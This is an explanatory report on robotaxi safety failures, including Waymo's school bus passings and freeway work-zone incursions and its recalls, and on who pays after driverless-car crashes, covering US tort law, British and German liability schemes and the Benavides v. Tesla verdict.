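On 5 November, the first day of that rollout, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), which lists 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a student was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have had the update yet. If so, Waymo's assurance was premature, but those passes don't prove that the correction failed. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in the city from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from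 3 to 7 p.m.

Waymo refused to suspend service. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

Cars with the update then passed more school buses. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody on board stopped for a bus that was loading students in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had worked correctly until it sent the query, so correcting its priorities could not have prevented this incident. A safety case for the claim that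 the car will wait for school buses has to include evidence about the remote assistants too.

Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Austin's schools had reported thousands of violations that year, most of them by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). (Despite the headline, the NTSB had not yet determined a cause.) Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers could therefore be true while its cars kept breaking the law. To check the claim, someone would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered and what share of them it passed, but neither figure is public.

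On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy worked. It covers 2,895 Waymos. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This suggests some improvement, but part of that period was the summer holiday, and police can issue a citation only if someone reports the event. The event of 22 September 2025 led to no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. A count of all such events since March would be much better evidence.

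### Waymo and the freeway road works

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign into planned road works on a Phoenix freeway, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it found out about closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes by driving between the cones, much as the truck did in the invented road-works argument. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the software had failed to recognise the road works, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

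The new software was meant to recognise road works better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car when it might be inside them. Waymo also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a closure. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. According to the filing, freeway operations resumed on 25 June, but press reports date the return of passenger rides to late July, so the cars probably carried no public passengers in the first weeks.

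On 5 November, three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, one tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the DMV then barred Waymo from driverless rides and driverless testing on every freeway in the state. The order took effect on 11 November but became public only on 17 November.

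The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the order will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo's cars must be able to detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

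Waymo replied that the US 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with state officials to resume freeway service. It also paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else while it reviewed the cars' performance. Waymo had offered these rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). City service continued, and so did freeway testing with a specialist behind the wheel. The DMV does not appear to have lifted its order by early December.

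The absence of collisions is good news but weak evidence of safety. Even if each entry into a closure had a 63% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of three entries without one, so three entries without a collision can't rule out a very dangerous situation. Waymo's stronger argument is that it has stopped driverless freeway rides even in states that didn't order it to.

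### A good average and a failed claim

*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports the state's warning alongside the company's good crash record. Both can be right, because the human benchmark behind that record leaves out freeways. The comparison with human drivers therefore doesn't show how safely the cars handle freeway road works, which is the concern at issue.

The school bus incidents did happen on city streets, but Waymo's overall injury crash rate would hardly have changed even if children had been hit. Claims Journal reports 25 documented cases of Waymo cars failing to stop for school buses, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. If three of those cars had each hit a child, Waymo's injury crashes through June would have risen from about 183 to 186, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still have rounded to 82%. Testing the claim that Waymo's cars stop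 for school buses therefore requires a separate count.

### What a recall adds

When a manufacturer recalls a car for a safety defect, it accepts that the car posed an unreasonable risk in some situation. That is hard to reconcile with a safety case that claimed the absence of unreasonable risk for the same software, so a reader should ask which claim the company changed afterwards. If the company corrected only the code, the safety case's argument would still have the same gap.

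Robotaxis rarely have to go to a garage for a recall, and the company may file the recall before or after the repair. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerned Waymos that had hit chains and gates, and covered only software that the company had begun to replace in November 2024. Waymo had also finished the school bus update before it filed that recall, but it filed the road works recall before the repair. The June version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) described the remedy only as one that would "enhance" performance, and the July version described the actual changes.

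Another remedy is to restrict where the cars drive. Waymo recalled its software in 2026 because cars on faster roads might slow down for standing water and then drive into it. While working on a permanent fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all the cars had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA.

The dates and explanation in each recall filing are more useful than a company's total number of recalls. Ranking companies by that total would be a mistake, because a company that monitors its cars closely will find more faults, and one that reports nothing may not be looking.

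### Indicators and limits

The rising rate of bus passings in October 2025 worked as a safety performance indicator should, because it led engineers to the fault. For every important claim, a reader should ask which quantity the company monitors and what value would make it act. Uber could have built such an indicator from its videos of operators looking away from the road, but did not.

The indicator also needs a denominator, which is the number of stopped school buses the cars encounter. Suppose a company claims that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one in 1,000 of them. By the rule of three, supporting that claim at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If the fleet met 100 stopped buses each school day, this would take six weeks. Less than three weeks after finishing its update, Waymo claimed to be better than human drivers. Its fleet may meet far more than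 100 buses a day, and human drivers are a low standard, but outsiders can't judge the claim without the number of encounters.

Until the evidence arrives, the company can narrow its operating domain. Austin's school district, for example, demanded that Waymo stay off the roads for about eight hours a day. Waymo had a reasonable counter-argument that human drivers might have replaced some of its trips and passed buses too. But anyone on the street could have checked whether Waymo was complying with the district's proposal, which they can't do with a software update.

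Freeway closures are a stronger case for narrowing the domain, because a robotaxi can usually reach its destination on city streets. A reader should compare the company's stated limits before and after an incident, and ask what evidence it required before removing a restriction.

### How long a fix takes and whether it holds

Waymo took 56 days to correct its fleet after the first known school bus event, and 79 days to finish the road-works update after the first Phoenix incursion. The public was exposed for less time on freeways, because Waymo restricted driving there within a day of the May incidents. But its cars kept driving past schools throughout the 56 days. So a reader should note when the company limited the danger as well as when it installed the permanent fix.

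A quick correction does little good if the problem returns. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars missed signs at ramps that led into planned roadworks, and the company responded by improving how the cars handled closures. A month later, its cars in California entered roadworks by driving between cones on the freeway itself. The cause of the school bus failures also changed, from a software judgement in the autumn to a remote assistant's wrong answer in January. When the same failure keeps returning from different causes, the company should test for the failure directly. For closures, that means checking whether the car stays out of a closed lane under every kind of layout, closure notice and human instruction the company can arrange.

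In both the school bus and road-works faults, the software also gave one sensible aim too much weight over another. With school buses, it put avoiding obstruction ahead of waiting for children, and at road works it put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of a closed lane. The software could still have done perfectly in separate tests of each aim. Waymo has now had to reorder the car's priorities twice within eight months, so it would be fair to ask how it searches for other conflicts of this kind.

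### Candour

A company's first statement after an incident is worth saving and comparing with what it later tells a regulator. Cruise's early accounts omitted the dragging, which was the most important fact about its car's behaviour. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's statement in June 2026 referred to "an area of improvement" around freeway construction zones. Waymo was much blunter in its recall filing, where it acknowledged that its cars might "enter and drive at speed" in such zones. The filing, which was public, also gave the dates, the number of cars and a cause.

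There is no sign that Waymo hid an incident from regulators as Cruise did. It was least candid in its letter to Austin's schools, which gave an assurance on the first day of a rollout that took almost two weeks. A more careful letter would have said how many cars in Austin had the update and when the rest would get it, so the district could decide whether to warn its bus drivers in the meantime.

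## Finding out who pays after a crash

A recall can correct a fleet, but it doesn't compensate people the cars have already hurt. They have to find somebody who is legally responsible, and what they must prove depends on where the crash happened. Congress has passed no law on liability for self-driving cars, and H.R. 7390 would leave ordinary lawsuits in place. Injured Americans therefore rely on state law that developed to deal with human drivers and faulty products.

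### Whom a pedestrian can sue

Suppose a driverless taxi in an American city hits a man in a crosswalk and breaks his hip. He has $60,000 in medical bills and loses $20,000 in wages. His lawyer expects a jury to add about $70,000 for pain, so the claim is worth about $150,000.

Someone injured in a crash with a human driver would sue the driver for negligence. According to the National Academies, car accidents lead to more injury lawsuits than any other kind of accident, so lawyers and insurers have plenty of practice at valuing and settling them. If the car was driving itself, the injured person has more companies to consider. *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a guide from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists vehicle makers, software developers, fleet operators, component suppliers and remote operators as possible defendants.

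If one company developed the system and runs the fleet, an injured person has an obvious defendant. If three companies shared the work, the injured person's lawyer will probably sue all three, because each can blame the others and the lawyer can't tell who is right until he sees their records. The lawyer should write to the companies at once and demand that they keep the sensor recordings, the messages to remote assistants and the details of the software version.

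Many claims end soon after that. If the video shows the car driving into a man who had a walk signal, the company may well pay $150,000 rather than argue about it in public. If the company refuses to pay, he has to prove negligence or a defect.

### Proving that somebody was careless

To win a negligence claim, someone injured in a crash must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injury, and that they suffered a loss. Breach is the difficult part to prove when a computer was driving, because courts ask whether a person or a company was careless.

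An injured pedestrian has a fairly simple case if a human running the service made a mistake, such as a remote assistant giving the car a wrong answer. If the software misjudged where he was walking, he would need to show that the manufacturer failed to use reasonable care in planning or designing the product, according to Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms*. The company's safety case could help either side. It may show years of careful testing, or it may contain a warning about pedestrians at night that managers read and accepted.

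### Proving a defect

A product liability claim concerns the car rather than the company's conduct. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a badly assembled sensor. This category seldom applies to software, because every car gets the same copy. A failure to warn is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings. The man on the crosswalk never received any, so he would have to show that a better warning to somebody else would have prevented the crash. His most likely claim is therefore the third kind, a design defect.

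*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) explains that Florida courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. A jury might quickly agree that a robotaxi should stop for a man on a crosswalk. Under the risk-utility test, the injured man must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger and show that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

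With a learned driving model, the plaintiff's experts can't simply point to a bad line of code. They might propose another sensor, or a separate braking system that doesn't rely on the model, but they would have to show that the change would have prevented this crash without causing others.

Federal courts generally don't let a jury treat a repair made after an injury as proof of a defect, because that could discourage repairs. This rule can exclude the company's own software update, even when it looks like an ideal example of an alternative design. California's state courts do allow such evidence in strict product liability cases, so the same claim can be stronger there than in federal court.

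A Florida statute requires courts to judge a design by the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product. If a company built a car in 2024 and updated its software in 2026, a court would have to decide which year's state of the art applies. Skadden's *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless* (2019) adds that in many states a manufacturer generally isn't liable if it took reasonable care and its product met the state of the art.

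### What the experts cost

Suppose the man needs three experts, on software, sensors and crash reconstruction, and each works 200 hours at $500 an hour. They would cost $300,000, twice the value of his claim. American courts rarely make the loser pay all of the winner's expert fees. His lawyer probably works for a third of any award, and has no good reason to advance $300,000 to earn $50,000.

These invented figures illustrate a real problem. If the same crash had killed him and his family had a claim worth $20 million, the experts would cost 1.5% of it. Product liability therefore works better for deaths and very severe injuries than for a broken hip, unless the company chooses to settle.

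Changes to lawyers' fees could also affect his chances. *Ralph Nader to Uber* (Walford, 2026) describes a proposed California ballot measure, backed by Uber, that would cap lawyers' shares in car accident cases at 25%. Uber argues that victims would keep more of the money, and the man would keep another $12,500 of his $150,000. Critics reply that lawyers would turn down more cases. Both effects are plausible, and a difficult claim against a self-driving company is the kind lawyers would turn down first.

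### Whether meeting a safety standard is a defence

Meeting a standard usually helps a company's defense but doesn't end the case. Florida law, for example, presumes that a product is not defective if it met the government safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, but the injured person can rebut the presumption. The federal vehicle standards barely cover how a car should drive itself, so a company could meet all of them and gain little protection in a case about a car that failed to yield.

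Compliance with UL 4600 or another private standard is evidence that a company took care, but weaker evidence that its design was safe, because UL 4600 lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. A jury may also hear that a company ignored a standard its competitors followed.

Compliance matters most for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on these awards, argues that a carmaker that followed industry standards should not have to pay them in a strict liability case. It relies on a Florida Supreme Court decision about a drug manufacturer, but it also cites a federal ruling that compliance weighs against punitive damages but does not alone rule them out. The federal ruling's position seems easier to defend, because a company can meet every published standard and still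 know about a danger that no standard covers.

### A duty of care for computer drivers

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman want to spare people like the man with the broken hip from having to prove a software defect. They propose that state legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver" and let juries judge its driving as they judge a person's. Under the proposal in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, the computer driver would be negligent whenever it failed to imitate or exceed the care expected of an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances, and the manufacturer would pay for that negligence.

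The man's lawyer could then show the jury the video and ask whether a careful driver would have stopped. Neither side would need to explain the neural network, and the case would cost about as much as an ordinary traffic claim.

The standard is a reasonable driver, not an average one, so a fleet's good record would not excuse a crash. A human driver with a clean 30-year record still has to pay after running a red light and causing a crash, and a robotaxi company whose cars have 82% fewer injury crashes would have to pay for the same mistake. The standard also protects the company. If the man had run out from behind a van and no reasonable driver could have stopped in time, his claim would fail.

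A duty of care for computer drivers would still leave gaps. Suppose the street was so dark that no human could have seen the victim, but the car's lidar should have detected him. A computer driver that hit him would have matched a careful human, so he would need product liability to argue that the car should have done better. Negligence also leaves victims unpaid when nobody fell short of the standard of care. The duty of care would therefore work best as an addition to product liability, and victims would lose more than they gained if a legislature used it as a replacement.

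The proposal also covers crashes in which the computer has just handed control to a human. If a Level 3 car prompts the human to take over two seconds before an impact, a rule that simply treats the human as the driver from then on would put the blame on someone who had no time to act. Koopman calls this putting people in the "moral crumple zone". AutoVision News traces the phrase to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who used it to describe human operators taking the blame when a complex automated system malfunctions. Koopman and Widen therefore propose rules for when a human's failure to take over counts as contributory negligence.

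*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) also gives a constitutional reason for a new category. In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicle equipment, while states regulate drivers. Widen and Koopman argue that once software replaces the driver, responsibility for liability rules could shift to the federal government. Calling the software a driver would keep those rules with the states.

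Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist, made a similar argument without a statute to support it when he sued General Motors in 2018. He alleged that one of its self-driving cars had driven negligently when it changed lanes and knocked him down. The parties settled, so no court decided whether the argument was sound. Greenberg Traurig reports that no legislature has yet adopted a "reasonable computer driver" standard.

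### Britain and Germany

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the man would claim from the car's insurer. He would have to show that the car caused the accident while it was driving itself, but not that anybody was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer would pay him, though less if he was partly to blame, and could then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) gives the manufacturer and the software provider as examples of who that might be.

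*Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that the insurer can limit or refuse payment if someone altered the software without permission or failed to install a required update. The Act's wording is narrower and lets a policy exclude losses suffered by an insured person who made the change or ignored a safety-critical update. An injured pedestrian would still get paid, and the insurer could pursue the person responsible.

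The British scheme looks excellent for victims, but nobody has tested it on a real fleet. It applies only to vehicles the government has listed, and Simmons & Simmons report that in February 2026 there was still no list. The main provisions of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which ministers will authorise self-driving vehicles, are due in the second half of 2027.

In Germany, liability starts with the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it and bears its costs. Under the Road Traffic Act, the keeper is liable for injuries that arise from the vehicle's operation, even if nobody was careless, unless an extraordinary outside event caused the accident. Insurance is compulsory, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. For crashes caused by automated driving, the law doubles the usual limit for deaths and injuries to €10 million per accident. To recover more than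 that, a victim has to prove fault or use another law.

The manufacturer is separately liable for defects, and the keeper's insurer can claim against the manufacturer after paying the victim. An EU directive will make such claims easier for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove one.

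| Rules | Who normally pays the pedestrian | What he must prove | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2018 Act | The car's insurer | The car caused the accident while driving itself | None for injuries |
| Germany, keeper's liability | The keeper's insurer | The injury arose from the car's operation | €10 million per accident |
| Typical US state | The company that settles or loses in court | Carelessness or a defect | Usually none on compensation, though insurance may run out |

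In Britain and Germany, the insurer and the manufacturer still have an expensive argument about the software, but they can have it after the man has paid his hospital bills.

### Texas and California

American states that license driverless cars mostly require companies to have insurance and leave the courts to decide who must pay. Texas's new permit system took full effect on 28 May 2026. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, lists the system's main requirements, which include insurance or self-insurance, a recording device, a plan for emergency crews and the ability to reach a minimal risk condition. None of them obliges the company to accept liability for crashes.

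The newsletter recommends that Texas add such a condition. The company would accept all liability for crashes that happen while its system is in control, and could then recover money from its suppliers. The victim would deal with one defendant, much as in Britain. No state has formally adopted this rule.

Since 1 July 2026, California's AB 1777 has let police send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law with the automated system on. Previously, officers had no driver to ticket. The law also requires companies to provide an emergency hotline and a voice link to the car, and to be able to move cars out of an area within two minutes of a police request. The notices can affect the DMV's decisions on permits, but the law doesn't compensate people injured in a crash. An injured person's lawyer might still find a notice useful, because breaking a traffic law is often good evidence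 of negligence.

Greenberg Traurig cites minimum insurance requirements of over $5 million for driverless testing in California, Nevada and Arizona, and unspecified commercial-level coverage in Texas, Florida and Illinois. Five million dollars would easily cover a broken hip, but it might not cover a crash that kills several people. Any further compensation would then depend on the company's own assets.

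### How to read a company's promise

A company that says it accepts liability may mean only that it will obey the law. A reader can find out whether it has promised more by checking which people and events the promise covers, how much the company will pay, and whether disputes go to court or private arbitration. The contract is better evidence than an executive's interview. But a contract with a car's buyer or passenger generally can't take rights away from a pedestrian who never agreed to it.

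**Waymo.** The newsletter Changing Lanes says that Waymo accepts operational liability and acts as the legal operator in every market. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber manages the cars, but Waymo keeps responsibility for the driving system. This helps a victim know whom to sue. But the newsletter quotes no contract in which Waymo promises to pay, and Waymo does not appear to have published a promise to compensate everyone its cars hit. Even as the operator, it can deny that the car drove badly or dispute the size of a claim. Riders in Austin and Atlanta book through Uber, whose American terms require arbitration for most disputes. A pedestrian who has not agreed to those terms can go to court.

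**Tesla.** The owner's manual for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) makes the driver responsible for the car's speed and control at all times. That is normal for driver assistance, although the product's name suggests otherwise. Tesla's purchase agreement requires buyers to arbitrate disputes and give up class actions. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin have no customer at the wheel, so the company would be the natural defendant after a crash. However, Changing Lanes reports that Tesla has not disclosed how it insures the service.

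In March 2022, Mercedes-Benz executives told the magazine Road & Track that the company would accept legal responsibility for its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. The magazine reported that drivers were no longer legally liable for the car's operation while the system was on. Koopman objected in September 2023 that Mercedes had committed itself only to liability for product defects, which the law already imposed, and not for negligent driving. A driver could still have to pay if the car drove badly and nobody could prove a defect.

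The American subscription terms of March 2024 support Koopman. Changing Lanes reports that they make the driver a "fallback-ready user" who is always responsible for their own actions, and limit the company's liability under negligence, product liability and strict liability. They also require arbitration. The customer's insurance pays first, and the terms waive subrogation, the insurer's right to recover its payment from whoever was at fault. British law also makes the insurer pay first, but lets it recover its payment from the manufacturer.

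In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker **BYD** promised to cover losses that its automated parking system causes in China. Owners can go to the company's service department instead of their insurer, so an accident need not raise their premiums. BYD went further than Mercedes did, because owners don't have to prove a defect. But the pledge doesn't cover driving on the road, and parking happens at walking pace, where most accidents damage cars without injuring anyone.

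| Company and system | What it has accepted | Limit on payment | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis | The role of legal operator, with no published promise to pay every victim | None published | Depends on the rider's terms; pedestrians are not bound |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Nothing beyond what the law imposes | No pledge to limit | Required of buyers |
| Tesla robotaxis | No published pledge | Insurance arrangements undisclosed | Depends on the rider's terms; pedestrians are not bound |
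| Mercedes Drive Pilot, US | Liability for product defects | The terms limit all of the subscriber's claims | Required of subscribers |
| BYD automated parking, China | Losses the system causes while parking | None announced | Not mentioned in the announcement |

### Benavides v. Tesla

The largest American verdict so far involved a driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

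The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records facts that count against both McGee and Tesla. McGee told police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit, and he knew that he was responsible for watching the road. In the three months he had owned the car, it had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention.

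Tesla had recorded this behaviour but hadn't significantly restricted his use of the system. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, yet it let Autosteer run on the two-lane country road where he crashed. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and didn't brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash. At 62 mph the car was then about 46 metres away, too close for even an attentive driver to react and stop.

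McGee testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. But the court found no evidence that he had watched a commercial in which Tesla said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons.

Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued Tesla, and their claims of defective design and failure to warn went to trial. They argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, used a camera to check that drivers were watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first such case with a third-party victim. Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Jurors may find it easier to blame a driver who is suing over his own crash than to deny compensation to an injured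 bystander.

On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, reports that the jury set compensatory damages at $59 million for the family and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed only its share of that:

0.33 × $59 million = $19.5 million  
0.33 × $70 million = $23.1 million

That comes to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. Insurance Journal (2026) notes that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs couldn't collect his 67% from Tesla, so even a huge verdict may not fully compensate victims if the other person at fault has little money. A driverless car has no driver to bear that share of the fault, though a jury could still divide the fault among several companies or assign some to another motorist.

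Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July.

Business groups led by the Chamber of Commerce also supported the appeal. They argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that the three extra technologies were not industry custom, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there and get hit from behind. They warn that manufacturers will leave out helpful features if each one creates a duty to add more.

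The point about braking is good, but the other two are less convincing because General Motors had sold a driver-assistance system since 2017 that worked only on mapped highways and watched the driver with a camera, and Tesla had already written a rule in its manual about where Autopilot was suitable. Koopman (2023) had told Congress before the trial, in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, that vehicles with poor driver monitoring were prone to causing injury and death.

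The appeals court could uphold the liability finding but reduce the punitive damages. If the court does not reject punitive damages altogether, the three states want them capped at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The Washington Legal Foundation wants none, or at most an amount equal to that share.

| Possible result | Compensation owed by Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
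| The judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| Tesla wins outright | None | None | None |

Only the last two results would cost Tesla less than the settlement it refused. Much depends on which figure the court multiplies to set the limit. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above the $200 million award.

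Tesla may also have lost sympathy through its conduct during the lawsuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Judge Bloom penalised the company in October 2025 for violations she called "willful". Tesla had denied having certain crash data, which an independent researcher then recovered. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) had listed secrecy, exaggerated safety claims and hindsight bias among the factors that could affect manufacturers in court. The man with the broken hip may likewise need a judge's help to get evidence, because the company holds most of it.

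The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### The Fong amendment

Congress can also change who pays by protecting a potential defendant from liability. In May 2026, Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, proposed such protection for ride-hailing companies in an amendment to the BUILD America 250 Act. NACo (2026), the national association of American counties, describes the bill as a five-year, $580 billion plan for roads, transit and railways.

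The amendment concerns vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrongdoing, as an employer often must for an employee. Under certain circumstances, it would prevent a company such as Uber from being held liable solely because it owned or maintained the network that a driver used. It would override state laws that say otherwise. Congress gave car rental companies a comparable protection in 2005.

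The man on the crosswalk could still sue a human Uber driver who hit him, but he might lose his claim against Uber. The amendment as reported does not protect the developer of an automated driving system, so he could still sue Waymo if one of its driverless cars hit him on a trip booked through Uber. This provision concerns human drivers, though the consumer advocate Ralph Nader has criticised it as part of a campaign by Uber to limit its liability for both human drivers and autonomous vehicles.

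Fong argues that lawsuits have made rides too expensive. He says government-mandated insurance takes about a third of a ride-hailing fare in California and nearly half in Los Angeles. *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* (Short, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied for the protection. Cheaper insurance could lower fares, but victims, their health insurers and drivers would bear more of the cost of injuries.

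Opponents of the amendment are most concerned about sexual assault. Wilson (2026), in *Federal Measure Could Undermine State Rideshare Safety Laws*, reports that more than 275 women in state legislatures signed a letter asking the Speaker of the House to reject it. They wrote that the amendment would make holding the companies accountable far harder, and sometimes effectively impossible, when someone assaults a passenger or driver. An Arizona passenger who accused her Uber driver of rape had recently won an $8.5 million verdict against the company from a federal jury.

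The House transportation committee adopted the amendment on 22 May and then approved the whole bill. Neither appears to have become law by early December. If the bill lapses in January, a member could still propose the same protection in the next bill.

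## Judging what accepted liability adds to a safety claim

A self-driving company's promise to pay for crashes even where the law wouldn't require it may signal that its cars are safe, because the promise costs a company with dangerous cars more than one with safe cars. It also gives the company an incentive to prevent crashes and provides compensation for people who get hurt. Liability can also make evidence public when a case goes to court. These four effects don't always occur together. For instance, a company that pays victims quickly may keep the evidence out of court.

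### What the promise costs per mile

Suppose two robotaxi companies pay in full for the harm their cars cause. All the figures in this example are assumed. The safer company's cars cause one death per 100 million miles, and each death costs it $10 million:

$10 million ÷ 100 million miles = $0.10 per mile

The other company's cars are three times as deadly, so it pays 30 cents a mile for deaths. Both companies charge $2 a mile and spend $1.50 on cars, charging, cleaning and staff. After paying for deaths, the safer company earns 40 cents a mile. The worse one still earns 20 cents, so it has no reason to stop operating.

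Injuries and punitive damages make the gap wider.

| Assumed cost per mile | Safer company | Worse company |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths: one or three per 100 million miles, at $10 million each | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| Injury crashes: one or three per million miles, at $50,000 each | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| Punitive damages: $100 million after one in ten of the worse company's deaths | None | $0.30 |
| Total | $0.15 | $0.75 |
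| Profit on a $2 fare after $1.50 of other costs | $0.35 | Loss of $0.25 |

Without punitive damages, the worse company would still earn 5 cents a mile. It would lose money only if its cars were more than about 3.3 times as dangerous as its rival's, and even then investors may fund its losses for years to win a market. Punitive damages make it unprofitable in this example, but they depend on juries and apply whether or not the company has promised anything.

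The promise also costs less than the table shows, because the law already makes companies pay for some crashes. If victims would recover half their losses without the promise, promising to pay the rest adds 7.5 cents a mile to the safer company's costs and 22.5 cents to the worse one's. A promise that only repeats the law, as Mercedes's did for product defects, adds no cost for either company.

### Reading the promise as a signal

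The best argument for treating a promise as a signal comes from the economics of warranties. Buyers can't easily check how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used a mathematical model to show that a warranty against breakdowns can therefore stand in for a claim about quality. If a seller offers less than a full warranty, rational buyers conclude that it is trying to mislead them. Grossman applies similar reasoning to boxes of apples. If an honest seller says a box holds "at least six" apples, it must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more.

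The model fits robotaxis poorly, so a company's refusal to pay for their crashes doesn't necessarily mean, as it would in the model, that the company expects many of them. In the model, buyers punish a weak warranty by refusing to buy, but a robotaxi can hit a cyclist who was never a customer. The model also assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, but crashes also depend on other drivers, some of whom run into the back of a robotaxi. A company with excellent cars might reasonably refuse to pay for those crashes.

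Grossman contrasts this model with one by the economist Michael Spence, in which many sellers compete and the better ones offer larger warranties. Buyers in Spence's model need to know how warranties relate to quality across the market, and nobody knows this about self-driving companies. Changing Lanes calls liability a tool for sorting confident companies from bluffing ones, but its main evidence is a comparison of Waymo, Tesla and Mercedes. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, especially since they sell different kinds of product.

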